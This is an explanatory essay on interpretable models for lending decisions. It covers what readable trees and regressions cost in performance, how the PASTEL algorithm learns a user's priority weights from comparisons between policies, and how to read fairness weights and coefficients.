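Reward did not fall smoothly as the trees shrank. In a version of the spacecraft task with continuous engine power, the tree with 1,024 leaves averaged 236.5. Trees with 116 to 126 leaves averaged between 137 and 164, but a tree with 32 leaves averaged 206.4, just above the 200 that counts as solving the task. A tree with 31 leaves averaged 168.2. Results also varied widely between landings, with standard deviations of about 90 to 160. The best result among many tree sizes is probably due partly to luck, so the chosen tree needs a test on new episodes. Kohler and colleagues tested each of their selected policies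 on another 100 episodes.

### What readability costs on tables of attributes

Rudin claims that accuracy and readability do not *necessarily* conflict. A dataset on which the readable model is less accurate does not refute this, but a bank still needs to know how often that happens and how large the loss is. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, reports a comparison on nearly 100 benchmark datasets. A readable model lost no accuracy on almost 70% of them, but did on the rest. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, describe an older comparison on 16 drug-research tasks. The best readable method trailed the best opaque one by less than 5% in accuracy and 0.1 in AUC on average. They call this a limited penalty, but in lending an AUC difference anywhere near 0.1 would be large.

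Chen and colleagues' readable model matched its opaque rivals on credit data, but *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) finds a clear loss in performance on 20,000 applications to an online lender in Southern Europe. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792, so the network would correctly rank about 58 more of every thousand pairs of a defaulter and a repayer. The author calls this difference small and the readable model the "prudent default" where the law demands interpretability. That may be a sensible policy, but a lender would notice the difference, which is more than three times the 0.017 that Selbæk and Hammer found across their 13 datasets.

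There are two reasons not to treat 0.058 as the performance lost by using a readable model. First, the readable model was a plain logistic regression on standardised numbers, without the thresholds that added 0.03 on the home-equity data, and the study did not test an additive score. Second, the model's probabilities were poor. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, was 0.162. Lower is better, and giving every applicant a 15.2% risk, the actual default rate, would score about 0.129, though the author considers 0.162 good. The model can still rank applicants usefully, but a bank could not rely on its probabilities to set the cut-off. A better-built readable model might close some of the gap.

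Researchers often cite *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that there is no trade-off between readability and performance. Bell and colleagues trained models to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail and which of 21,613 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. On both tasks, the best opaque model and the best readable model differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point.

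However, Bell and colleagues also used a measure closer to the real decision. Tax assessors can inspect only a quarter of the houses, so the measure is the share of the top-ranked quarter that really are expensive. The best opaque model was right 85% of the time and the best readable one 78%. On the student data, the two tied at 77%. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that public agencies should generally choose models this way, because they have a fixed number of places or visits to allocate. A bank with a fixed lending budget should likewise compare models on the loans it would actually make, because models with the same overall accuracy can differ on those loans.

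Bell and colleagues also found that people understood the readable models no better than the opaque ones. A bank that gives up some accuracy for readability should therefore make sure readers benefit.

### Where small trees fall short

Ringer and Tokic's results show how much average reward was lost in distillation, before any pruning. The trees had up to 1,024 leaves.

| Task | Numbers describing the state | Neural network | Tree | Tree as share of network |
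|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole (CartPole) | 4 | 500 | 488 | 98% |
| Land a spacecraft (LunarLander) | 8 | 149 | 233 | 156% |
| Land with continuous engine power | 8 | 262 | 236 | 90% |
| Swim (Swimmer) | 8 | 355 | 355 | 100% |
| Run (HalfCheetah) | 17 | 8,898 | 5,023 | 56% |
| Walk on two legs (Walker2d) | 17 | 3,917 | 1,815 | 46% |

The tree that beat its teacher at landing had a weak teacher, whose score of 149 was well below the 200 needed to solve the task. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the teacher network had adapted too closely to its training experience and that the simpler tree generalised better. For running and walking, even unreadable trees lose a lot of performance, so a readable tree of this kind would probably lose more.

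Counting tasks as "solved" can hide losses like these. Kohler and colleagues report that fairly readable policies can solve HalfCheetah, but they set the threshold at 3,000, about a third of what the network in the table scored. That could be enough for a robot that only has to get across a room, but a bank would be unlikely to accept a policy that earned a third of the profit another could make.

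Running and walking each require six motor commands at every step, and each command can take any value within a range. A standard tree gives one fixed answer per leaf, so it needs many leaves to approximate a smooth response. Mistakes also accumulate, since one clumsy step makes the next one harder. A simple lending policy chooses between two actions and makes only one decision per applicant. This difference seems to matter more than the number of inputs, because the home-equity model used 23 attributes without losing accuracy, while the walking tree had only 17 inputs. A bank that makes one such decision per applicant should see little or no loss in performance if its attributes are meaningful. The loss is likely to be greater if the bank sets a loan amount and an interest rate for each person, or plans for the effect of today's loans on later applicants.

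Among control tasks, the number of inputs does help predict how readable the best policies will be. When Kohler and colleagues tried to predict this from each task's characteristics, the number of inputs was the most useful one, accounting for 81% of the predictive importance when they measured readability by computing time and 36% when they measured it by size. Small policies could solve Pong, which had 20 inputs, but not Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs and 18 actions. The experiment is the clearest sign of where current methods stop working, but it does not prove that no readable policy for Seaquest exists. The largest trees had a nominal 128 nodes, and the researchers trained only about 400 policies for all the Atari games together.

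Those 180 inputs were already named quantities, such as the positions of objects. Starting from the raw picture is harder still. Qian and colleagues did this for MsPacman and state in one passage that their tree outperforms the neural network it imitates, but their detailed results show only that it matches the network almost exactly. In RoadRunner, the trees achieved 98.9% and 102.7% of the returns of two differently trained networks. A third network output the same action throughout each game, so a tree with a single leaf could copy it perfectly. Matching a network's score therefore means little when the network plays badly.

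The trees scored well at imitating the two good teachers, but their sixteen unnamed inputs still come from a neural network. A lender using raw records of every card payment would face the same difficulty, because it would first have to turn those records into readable quantities such as "average spending on rent".

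## Learning what users want by comparing whole policies

The training methods described so far look for the policy with the highest reward or accuracy. A bank may also care about fairness or the number of questions in a decision tree, which are properties of the whole policy. For example, a gap in approval rates between groups can only be measured across many decisions, and a limit of 16 leaves applies to the whole tree without setting a limit for each branch. Before a computer can search for a policy that suits the bank, the builder has to find out how much the bank values each property.

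The most obvious way to learn what users want is to ask them. *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney, 2020) proposed this for a hypothetical loan policy. A policy maker would study charts of how profit and two measures of fairness trade off, then rate how much more important one criterion is than the other in each pair, on a scale from one to nine. A standard procedure would then convert the ratings into weights and check whether the ratings contradict each other.

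Most people find such ratings hard to give. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, asked ten people about systems for diagnosing cancer. All ten knew which kind of error they considered worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They found it easier to choose between two systems.

PASTEL, the algorithm by Milani and colleagues, shows the user two policies and asks which one they prefer. It estimates the user's priority weights from the answers, and between questions it creates new decision trees that score well under the current estimate.

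### Describing a policy by its properties

PASTEL represents each policy as a list of numbers, *f*, one for each property. A property can be anything a computer can calculate, such as the average reward, the depth of the tree or whether the tree uses a certain attribute. If the properties are approval rate and fairness, the three loan policies from the first section become A = (0.62, 0.82), B = (0.55, 0.94) and C = (0.48, 0.99).

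A second list, θ, contains the user's priority weight for each property. The utility of a policy is the weighted sum

utility = *f*·θ = *f*₁θ₁ + *f*₂θ₂.

The lender in the paper's example has θ = (0.3, 0.8). Its utility is 0.842 for A, 0.917 for B and 0.936 for C, so C suits it best.

Because the weights apply to properties, a choice between A and B also helps predict how the user would judge policies they have never seen. But the list has to contain everything the user cares about. If it leaves out losses from default, a user who picks A because it lends more safely will look like someone who wants a high approval rate.

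Most preference-based reinforcement learning tries to learn an unknown reward. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) describes a related line of work in which the objectives are known and only the user's weights are unknown. PASTEL's closest forerunner in that line is *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023). It proves that comparisons between policies can lead to a nearly optimal policy for a user, and that the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives. Users may also answer that they can't tell two policies apart, which PASTEL doesn't allow. The objectives must be rewards that add up over time, which excludes properties such as the depth of a tree.

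Milani and colleagues call PASTEL the first algorithm to train interpretable reinforcement-learning policies with preference feedback. The claim is limited to policies. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, had already learned readable trees from people's preferences, but their trees described the reward.

### The Bradley-Terry model

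People sometimes choose the option they like less, through carelessness or because the two are close. PASTEL allows for this with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and treats each choice as partly random:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*u*_A − *u*_B))).

Here *u* is the utility of a policy, and β sets how closely choices follow the utilities. At β = 0 the user is equally likely to pick either policy. For the lender above, B's utility is 0.075 higher than A's, so the model predicts that the lender will pick A 48% of the time at β = 1, 32% at β = 10 and 2% at β = 50.

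In the model, odds also multiply, so a user who prefers A to B at odds of 2 to 1, and B to C at 3 to 1, must prefer A to C at 6 to 1. The model can't represent someone who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when a computer fits the model to such a person anyway, it finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, counting each pair in proportion to how often it came up. The estimated weights for this user therefore depend partly on which questions the computer asked.

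### One answer, one update

After each answer, PASTEL adjusts its estimate by

θ ← θ + α(*o* − σ(θ·(*f* − *f*′)))(*f* − *f*′).

The two policies have properties *f* and *f*′. The user's answer *o* is 1 if they pick the first policy and 0 if they pick the second. σ is the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, which turns the difference in utility into a predicted probability, and α is the step size.

Suppose the estimate is θ = (0.3, 0.8), α is 1, and the user picks A over B.

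1. The difference in properties is (0.62 − 0.55, 0.82 − 0.94) = (0.07, −0.12).
2. The difference in utility is 0.3 × 0.07 − 0.8 × 0.12 = −0.075.
3. The predicted chance of choosing A is σ(−0.075) = 0.481.
4. The user did choose A, so the prediction error is 1 − 0.481 = 0.519.
5. The step is 0.519 × (0.07, −0.12) = (0.036, −0.062), which moves θ to about (0.34, 0.74).

The weight on approval rate goes up because A approves more people, and the weight on fairness goes down because A has the larger gap. If the user had picked B, θ would have moved to about (0.27, 0.86).

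A single answer changes little. C still has the highest utility, and the user would have to pick A over B eight times in a row before the estimate ranked A higher. A larger α would speed this up but also give a careless answer more influence. The properties also need comparable scales, because the step is proportional to the difference between the policies. If one property were the raw number of leaves, a difference of 100 leaves would outweigh any difference in fairness.

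The update leaves out β, so with enough answers, a user who chooses more consistently ends up with larger weights in the same proportions. These weights rank the policies the same way.

### The full procedure

PASTEL combines these updates with a search for new trees:

1. Train a complex policy by reinforcement learning, then use VIPER, the distillation method from the previous section, to produce trees of many different depths. Keep all of them.
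2. Start with three different guesses at θ. All three are guesses about the same user.
3. Remove every tree that another tree dominates.
4. Choose the most informative pair of the remaining trees and ask the user which is better.
5. Update all three guesses.
6. For each guess, create new trees that score well under it, and add them to the collection.
7. Repeat from step 3 until the questions run out. Each guess then votes for its favourite tree, and ties are settled at random.

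Step 3 avoids wasted questions. Anyone who values both approval rate and fairness will choose B over the dominated policy D from the first section, so asking a user to compare them would reveal nothing about how that user trades approval rate against fairness.

In step 4, the computer works out where θ would end up after each possible answer and picks the pair whose two results differ most in direction. It measures this by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. With θ = (0.3, 0.8) and α = 1, the cosine is 0.975 for A and C, 0.992 for A and B, and 0.995 for B and C. The user would therefore choose between A and C, which are furthest apart, so the answer moves θ more. The model's prediction is closest to even for B and C, at 49.5% to 50.5%, although Milani and colleagues describe this step as picking the most uncertain pair.

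Step 6 uses an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by recombining and altering the better ones. It repeatedly draws a few trees at random and makes the one with the highest utility a parent. Two parents can then swap subtrees (a node and everything below it). The algorithm can also mutate a tree by replacing a test or an action at random, refitting a subtree to the original policy's decisions in the cases that reach it, or replacing a subtree with a single action.

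In the short lending tree from the first section, a random mutation might raise the limit on repayments from 30% to 40% of income, so the €2,400 applicant would get the loan. Another mutation might replace the test on repayments with "decline" and turn away everyone who has missed a payment. The computer has to measure each new tree's approval rate and gap before it can calculate the tree's utility.

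For more than twenty years, researchers have combined evolutionary search with questions to a user. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) lists such methods, the oldest of which dates from 2003 and also learned a weighted sum from pairwise comparisons. PASTEL applies the idea to readable policies.

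### Tests on simulated users

Milani and colleagues tested PASTEL on two tasks, CartPole, which involves balancing a pole, and PotholeWorld, where a car chooses among three lanes to avoid potholes. They used no human subjects and did not test PASTEL on lending or fairness. The weights of 0.3 and 0.8 are only an illustration.

Each tree had four properties: its reward, its depth, its number of leaves, and whether it used a particular input (in CartPole) or a particular action (in PotholeWorld). The researchers simulated 35 users per task, one for each way of dividing a total weight of 1 among the four properties in steps of 0.25. They ran each simulated user three times, with 20 questions in CartPole and 40 in PotholeWorld.

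An alignment score measures the final tree's utility under the user's true weights. On this scale, 1 is the best result the evolutionary algorithm could find when it knew those weights, and 0 is the worst. PASTEL averaged 0.987 in CartPole and 0.977 in PotholeWorld. It clearly beat both VIPER, which ignores preferences, and a simpler method that compares the user's favourite tree so far with random challengers.

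These scores show that the procedure can recover weights well enough to choose a good tree when its assumptions hold. The simulated users had the weighted-sum preferences that PASTEL is designed to recover, and they answered according to the same Bradley-Terry formula it uses. The experiments therefore can't show whether real users behave this way.

The researchers also removed or changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

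| Version | CartPole | PotholeWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full PASTEL | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| No new trees | 0.887 | 0.935 |
| All questions first, new trees afterwards | 0.986 | 0.716 |
| No removal of dominated trees | 0.964 | 0.967 |
| Random choice of questions | 0.988 | 0.971 |

Choosing the questions by an elaborate method made no measurable difference compared with choosing them at random. With random questions, the score was marginally higher in CartPole, and the difference in PotholeWorld was about the size of the statistical error, although Milani and colleagues describe a minor drop in both tasks. A builder could start with random questions and save some work.

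The most worrying figure is 0.716, from the version in which the simulated users compared only the initial trees and the evolutionary algorithm then searched for the tree with the highest estimated utility. The search is probably responsible, because it can find trees that look excellent under slightly wrong weights but are much worse under the true ones. The researchers instead suggest that the initial trees were poor, so comparing them produced poor estimates, but the version without new trees also compared only the initial ones and scored 0.935. A bank that learns its priorities from a handful of existing policies and then optimises hard for them would run the same risk. Asking users about new policies as they appear gives them a chance to object.

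Another experiment varied the randomness of users' answers in CartPole. PASTEL did better than both alternatives at β = 10, 30 and 50, which the paper calls the easy, medium and hard settings. But in the paper's formula, a larger β makes answers less random, so the "hard" setting should be the easiest. Either the labels are reversed or the code uses β differently from the formula. If the formula is right, the researchers never tested users whose answers were more random than those in the main experiments.

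### Whether people choose by weighted sums

The study by Ali and colleagues comes closest to testing the central assumption with people. Participants compared pairs of diagnostic systems, and a computer inferred from their choices how they weighed correctly detected cancers against correctly cleared patients. It then used those weights to predict 15 further choices for each person. The predictions were right 73% to 100% of the time, with an average of 91%.

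That is encouraging, but there was only one trade-off to learn, and all ten participants had a graduate education. The study also had no baseline. Everyone's weights favoured detecting cancers, so the rule "choose the system that detects more" might have predicted many of the same choices.

People also change their minds. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time when the choice was controversial and, in the larger of the two studies, at most 1% of the time when it was clear. PASTEL removes the clear choices, so its questions will tend to be controversial.

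The Bradley-Terry model can account for random mistakes in people's answers. But Boerstler and colleagues also found that models fitted to different sessions with the same person made significantly different predictions, which suggests that some people had changed how they decide. Milani and colleagues explicitly assume that preferences are fixed. A bank could at least repeat a few questions on another day and check whether the answers and the resulting weights stay the same.

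Some people don't weigh properties against each other. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026) discuss participants who looked only at whether a kidney patient had any dependents, and ignored how many. A bank officer might similarly reject every policy with a gap above 10 points and otherwise want the highest approval rate. Both this officer and someone who weighs approval rate and fairness equally would choose B from the three loan policies. But equal weights would also favour a policy that approved 75% of applicants with a gap of 20 points, which the officer would reject. The evolutionary search looks for high-scoring policies like this one.

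Milani and colleagues point out that a suitable choice of properties can represent such preferences. The builder could add "gap of at most 10 points" as a yes-or-no property, but would first have to know that the officer has this limit. Cousins and colleagues instead use a person's choices to learn how that person simplifies each attribute, then combine the results, possibly with the Bradley-Terry model.

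The method by Quadt and colleagues finds thresholds with a decision tree. For each possible threshold, it counts the comparisons in which the preferred option was above and the rejected one below, subtracts those with the opposite pattern, and divides the absolute value of the difference by the total number of comparisons. Suppose the officer makes ten comparisons, preferring the policy that meets the 10-point limit in eight and the policy that breaks it in one, while in the last both policies fall on the same side. The limit then scores (8 − 1)/10 = 0.7. The threshold with the highest score becomes the first test in the tree. A tree of thresholds seems to suit the officer better than a weighted sum, but the evidence so far comes mainly from synthetic benchmarks, with one case study on car design.

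A weighted sum also undervalues compromises. In *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021), people compared a driving policy built for comfort with one built for speed. 60% preferred the comfortable one, but a majority preferred a random half-and-half mixture to either. With fixed weights, the mixture's utility would be the average of the other two, so it could never exceed both. Although these results describe majorities across a group rather than one person's choices, the same limitation applies to PASTEL. If B had a fairness of 0.90 instead of 0.94, neither A nor C would dominate it, but under any positive weights, A or C would have a higher utility than B, so PASTEL would never recommend B, even to a user who wanted something in between.

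Users may also misjudge what they are comparing. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, let 280 people correct a simulated agent that collected coloured balls and had to avoid lava. Three of the four groups then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose one. When the new policy was worse overall, people who saw both policies on the board where they had just corrected the agent chose the better one only 42.0% of the time. People who saw a board on which the two policies' scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time.

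The participants knew how many points each ball was worth, so these were errors, not differences in taste. PASTEL would have learned from them as if they were preferences. Showing users a table of measured properties would avoid this mistake, but users would have to imagine what an approval rate of 55% means for actual applicants. Milani and colleagues leave it to future work to find the best way to present policies.

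### Whose preferences, and the paper's own warning

PASTEL learns the priorities of whoever answers its questions. If that is the bank's risk manager, the weights don't measure what applicants want. Asking more people raises the problem of how to combine their answers. Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, had 837 people each make 20 choices between two hypothetical job-matching systems, then estimated the weight each person gave to seven measures. About 89% fell into two groups with no particular preference on any of the three fairness measures. The rest formed three small groups that disagreed about which fairness measures mattered. Averaging over all participants would mostly erase the views of these small groups.

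This result doesn't show that most people are indifferent to fairness. Participants saw a list of ten applicants with each system's predictions. The systems disagreed on only two applicants, and participants would have had to spot any unfairness themselves. Nearly 95% also said they had developed a machine-learning model, so they were not typical of job seekers or loan applicants.

Milani and colleagues warn that interpretable tools can create a "false impression of understanding", and that users may trust a system merely because of the label. They add that users may misunderstand their role, that the learned weights may misrepresent what they want, and that the final policy may not deliver it. They take three precautions:

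- The question is always the same simple one, which of two options the user prefers.
- The user sees the learned weights, one number per property, and can check whether they are right.
- The system shows which properties the final policy has, and to what degree.

The last precaution is probably the most useful, because a user can object to an approval gap of 18 points without knowing anything about θ. The second is weaker than it looks because people struggle to put numbers on their priorities, which is why PASTEL uses comparisons. Someone who can't say whether fairness deserves a weight of 0.8 or 0.5 may not notice when the computer gets that weight wrong.

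## Reading the weights on fairness and approval rate

In the lending example from Milani and colleagues, priority weights of 0.3 on approval rate and 0.8 on fairness mean that "the company prioritizes fairness over maximizing approvals". This describes reasonably well how the lender would choose among the three loan policies from the first section. But with a different set of policies, a lender with the same weights could choose almost entirely by approval rate.

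### Weights as an exchange rate

Policies A, B and C approve 62%, 55% and 48% of applicants, with fairness of 0.82, 0.94 and 0.99. The table gives their utilities under three pairs of weights. Only utilities in the same row are comparable.

| Weight on approval rate | Weight on fairness | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.742 | 0.722 | 0.681 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.720 | 0.745 | 0.735 | B |
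| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.842 | 0.917 | 0.936 | C |

As the weight on fairness grows, the choice moves from the policy with the highest approval rate to the one with the smallest gap. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so weights of 3 and 8 give the same choices as 0.3 and 0.8. The ratio 0.8/0.3 is about 2.7, which means the lender would give up to 2.7 percentage points of approval for one point (0.01) of fairness. This ratio is a value trade-off, which Keeney (2002) defines in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* as the gain on one objective that makes up for a loss on another. C is 5 points fairer than B, and its approval rate is 7 points lower. The lender would have accepted a loss of up to 13 points for that gain in fairness.

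A lender chooses A if its ratio is below 0.58, B if it is between 0.58 and 1.4, and C if it is higher. A lender with a ratio of 1.2 also gives fairness the larger weight, but would choose B. An applicant who reads that a lender "prioritises fairness" therefore can't tell whether it will pick the fairest policy. The lender with the estimated ratio of 2.7 would still choose C even if that estimate were almost twice the true ratio.

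An exchange rate also lets outsiders predict what the lender will do when a new policy becomes available. Suppose someone finds policy E, which approves 60% with a fairness of 0.95. Compared with C, it gains 12 points of approval and loses 4 points of fairness, which are worth 10.7 points of approval, so the lender should switch to E. If it keeps C, either the published weights are wrong or the lender cares about something the weights leave out.

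### Units and ranges

If the bank starts reporting fairness as a percentage, B scores 94 instead of 0.94, and the weight on fairness has to fall from 0.8 to 0.008 to keep every utility the same. The published weights are then 0.3 for approval rate and 0.008 for fairness, so approval rate appears to matter about 37 times as much as fairness, although no decision has changed.

The properties in PASTEL's tests had different units. In CartPole, the reward ran from 0 to 500 and the number of leaves from 1 to 1,024, while the use of a particular input was either 0 or 1. If the algorithm used the raw numbers and a user had a weight of 0.25 on each property, the number of leaves could change the utility by up to 256, but the use of the input could change it by only 0.25. Users therefore can't check their learned weights without knowing the units.

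Even with the same units, weights can be misleading if the available policies differ a lot on one property and hardly at all on another. Suppose a bank's policies approve between 30% and 80% of applicants, and their fairness ranges from 0.95 to 0.98. With weights of 0.3 on approval rate and 0.8 on fairness, approval rate can change the utility by 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.15, and fairness by only 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024. The company that "prioritises fairness" would choose the policy that approves 80% over the one that approves 30%, even if the first was the least fair and the second the fairest. Among A, B and C, with the same weights, approval rate can change the utility by 0.042 and fairness by 0.136.

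Decision analysts handle this with swing weights, which reflect how much the difference between the best and worst available options matters. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a 2024 supplement to the British government's guide to appraising policies, warns that weights must not come from importance alone. A family buying a car may consider safety very important, but if all the cars are about equally safe, safety should have little weight.

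People find this adjustment hard. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collected eight studies of how far people change their weights when the range of options changes. Several used an index that is 1 for a full adjustment and 0 for none, and in two studies it averaged 0.34.

Monat also shows how this can lead to a bad choice. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the buyer scores each attribute from 0 for the worst car to 10 for the best, the cheapest car wins easily, although it saves at most $200 and is worst or joint worst on everything else. Monat then calculates the weights that would result from an index of 0.62, about what one study found when people used swing weights. The cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94.

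Monat recommends a fixed scale whose ends reflect the decision maker's experience instead of the options at hand. Otherwise, one extra option can change what the weights mean. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (Wei and Niethammer, 2020) rescales each measure by the lowest and highest values seen in training, which removes the units. But if the bank rescaled A, B and C in a similar way, the same preferences would make the weight on fairness 3.2 times the weight on approval rate. Adding a useless policy with a fairness of 0.30 would raise this to 13 times. PASTEL keeps creating new trees, so it needs a fixed scale.

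PASTEL's users compare actual policies, which should reduce the risk of setting weights by importance alone, because each answer concerns a real difference between two policies. But someone who later sees only "fairness: 0.8" may take it as a measure of importance. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) found the same confusion in composite indicators, which combine several measures into one score. Developers of these indicators present the weights as measures of importance, although the ratio of two weights is a rate of exchange. In most of the cases examined, the correlations between the measures meant that no set of positive weights could have given them their stated importance.

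### Compromises that a weighted sum never chooses

Suppose a bank can choose among three other policies:

| Policy | Approval rate | Fairness | Utility with equal weights of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Cautious | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

None of the three policies dominates another, but no choice of positive weights gives the middle one the highest utility. If the weights add up to 1 and approval rate has weight *w*, the generous policy has a utility of 0.2 + 0.7*w* and the cautious one 0.9 − 0.7*w*. At least one of these is always 0.55 or more, while the middle policy stays at 0.50. On a chart of approval rate against fairness, the middle policy lies below the straight line that joins the other two, and a point below that line can't have the highest weighted sum.

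A manager who wants a balance would choose the middle policy, but no weights the bank could publish would represent this preference. An algorithm that assumes a weighted sum would still produce some. They might be close to 0.5 and 0.5, which looks like a preference for balance, but using them to choose a policy would select one of the extremes.

The same problem can hide compromises from the people who build policies. Wei and Niethammer point out that most methods for training fair models minimise

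error + λ × unfairness,

which is a weighted sum. A builder who tries many values of λ and plots the results may conclude that no compromise exists. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, note that many common types of policy can produce such dents. They seem especially likely with short trees or points tables, because there are only so many of them and the bank can't adjust them smoothly.

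One way around the problem is to toss a coin for each applicant and apply either the generous or the cautious policy. If the same district does better under both policies, the approval rate and fairness are both 0.55, and both are better than under the middle policy. But two people with identical applications could then get different answers, which would be hard to defend to the one the bank turned down.

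Wei and Niethammer, as well as Bian and colleagues, recommend a different formula, named after the mathematician Chebyshev. For each policy, the computer calculates how far each measure falls short of the best available value, multiplies this by the measure's weight, and keeps the larger result as the policy's score. It then chooses the policy with the lowest score. The best value here is 0.9 on both measures. The generous policy falls short by 0.7 on fairness and the cautious policy by 0.7 on approval rate, so with equal weights of 0.5 both score 0.35. The middle policy falls short by 0.4 on both measures and scores 0.20, so the computer chooses it. It would make the same choice with unequal weights, as long as the larger weight is less than 1.75 times the smaller.

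With the right weights, this formula can reach any policy on the frontier. But it counts only the worse of the two shortfalls, so the ratio of the weights is no longer an exchange rate. A reader therefore needs to know which formula the bank used.

### Which fairness, and whose weights

Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, list six value judgements that someone has to make:

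1. How to measure the benefit to the decision maker.
2. How to measure the benefit to the people affected.
3. Which groups to compare.
4. What gives people within those groups an equal claim.
5. Whether the aim is equality or something else, such as the best result for the worst-off group.
6. How much fairness should count when it conflicts with the decision maker's benefit.

A reader can learn only the answer to question 6 from a priority weight. The answers to questions 2 to 5 are in the definition of fairness, and each of those answers can change the decision.

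With fairness defined as one minus the approval gap, weights of 0.3 and 0.8 select C. If the aim is instead the best result for the worse-off district, fairness could be the approval rate in the south, which is 53% under A, 52% under B and 47.5% under C. A is then the fairest policy and also approves the most people, so any positive weights select it. The fourth question matters just as much, because if only applicants who would repay have an equal claim, the right measure is equal opportunity, which A satisfied and C missed by 15 points in the first section's illustration. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also notes that the achievable frontier depends critically on the fairness measure chosen.

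Readers may need more than a measure's name to know what it means. Bian and colleagues use "equal opportunity" differently from Hardt and colleagues, to mean that people with the same attributes get the same treatment whichever group they belong to. If A, B and C all ignore the applicant's district, all three are perfectly fair by Bian and colleagues' definition, and a weight on fairness has no effect on the choice.

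Bian and colleagues also distinguish between fairness in actions and fairness in outcomes. A job-training programme may admit two groups equally, but people who lack transport or have to care for relatives may get less out of it. In data from one such programme, they found that members of one group were almost 20% less likely to get an internship than members of the other. A bank could approve two districts at the same rate and still leave one with more loans that people can't repay.

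The weights also reflect particular people's priorities, and people in the same company may disagree. Suppose one manager has weights of 0.8 on approval rate and 0.3 on fairness, and another has the reverse. The first wants A and the second wants C. If the bank averages their weights, it gets 0.55 and 0.55 and chooses B, which was neither manager's first choice. B may be a reasonable compromise, but a reader who sees only the average would not know that the managers disagreed.

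Under the British guidance, analysts should record disagreements that a group cannot resolve and then test whether they affect the result. In its example, raising one weight from 50% to 60% and cutting two others by five points each swaps the first and second options. Among A, B and C, the bank chooses C whether it would give up two or three points of approval for a point of fairness, but its choice does depend on whether it would give up one point or two.

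Hertweck and colleagues want decision makers and the people affected to have a say in these judgements. A reader can't tell from the weights 0.3 and 0.8 whether the bank consulted any applicants.

### Coefficients on people's attributes

The weights in a points score or a logistic regression are coefficients, which are applied to an applicant's attributes to help decide about that person within one policy. A bank uses priority weights instead to help it choose between policies. It can use them even to compare decision trees, which have no coefficients.

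Readers can easily draw the wrong conclusion about a bank's priorities from the coefficients in its decision rule. A bank that cares a lot about fairness might add a positive coefficient for southern applicants to shrink the approval gap, if the law allows it. A reader who regards any coefficient on district as discrimination would misread that bank's priorities. The absence of such a coefficient also does not mean that the gap is small.

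Suppose a bank uses logistic regression to set each applicant's chance of approval, and the coefficient for a missed payment is −0.69. For an applicant who would otherwise have a 60% chance, the effect is as follows:

1. The odds of approval are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5.
2. The odds ratio is e^(−0.69), or about 0.5, so the missed payment cuts the odds to 0.75.
3. Odds of 0.75 correspond to a chance of 0.75/1.75, or about 43%.

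The missed payment halves the odds rather than the chance, and the drop in percentage points depends on where the applicant started. Someone at 90% would fall to 82%, and someone at 10% to about 5%. If the coefficient applies to each missed payment, an applicant at 43% after the first would fall to 27% after a second.

Many banks would instead predict the chance of repayment and approve everyone above a cut-off, such as the one third calculated in the first section. If the same coefficient applied to repayment, an applicant whose chance fell from 60% to 43% after a missed payment would still get the loan, but one whose chance fell from 45% to 29% would not. The coefficient alone doesn't show which applicants would lose a loan because of a missed payment.

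The units also affect how large a coefficient looks. A coefficient of 0.0005 per euro of monthly income adds up to 0.5 for every extra €1,000, although it looks negligible next to −0.69.

### When the sign misleads

Readers may look only at a coefficient's sign and ignore its size. A minus sign means that raising the coefficient's attribute lowers the score if nothing else changes. But other attributes often change too, and the sign doesn't show whether the attribute itself makes people less likely to repay.

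Suppose a policy has a coefficient of −0.4 for each open credit account and +0.6 for each account in good standing. A new account in good standing adds to both counts and raises the score by 0.2, so the policy doesn't penalise people simply for opening accounts, even though the minus sign seems to. The −0.4 compares two people with the same number of accounts in good standing, so the one with more open accounts must have an extra one that is not in good standing.

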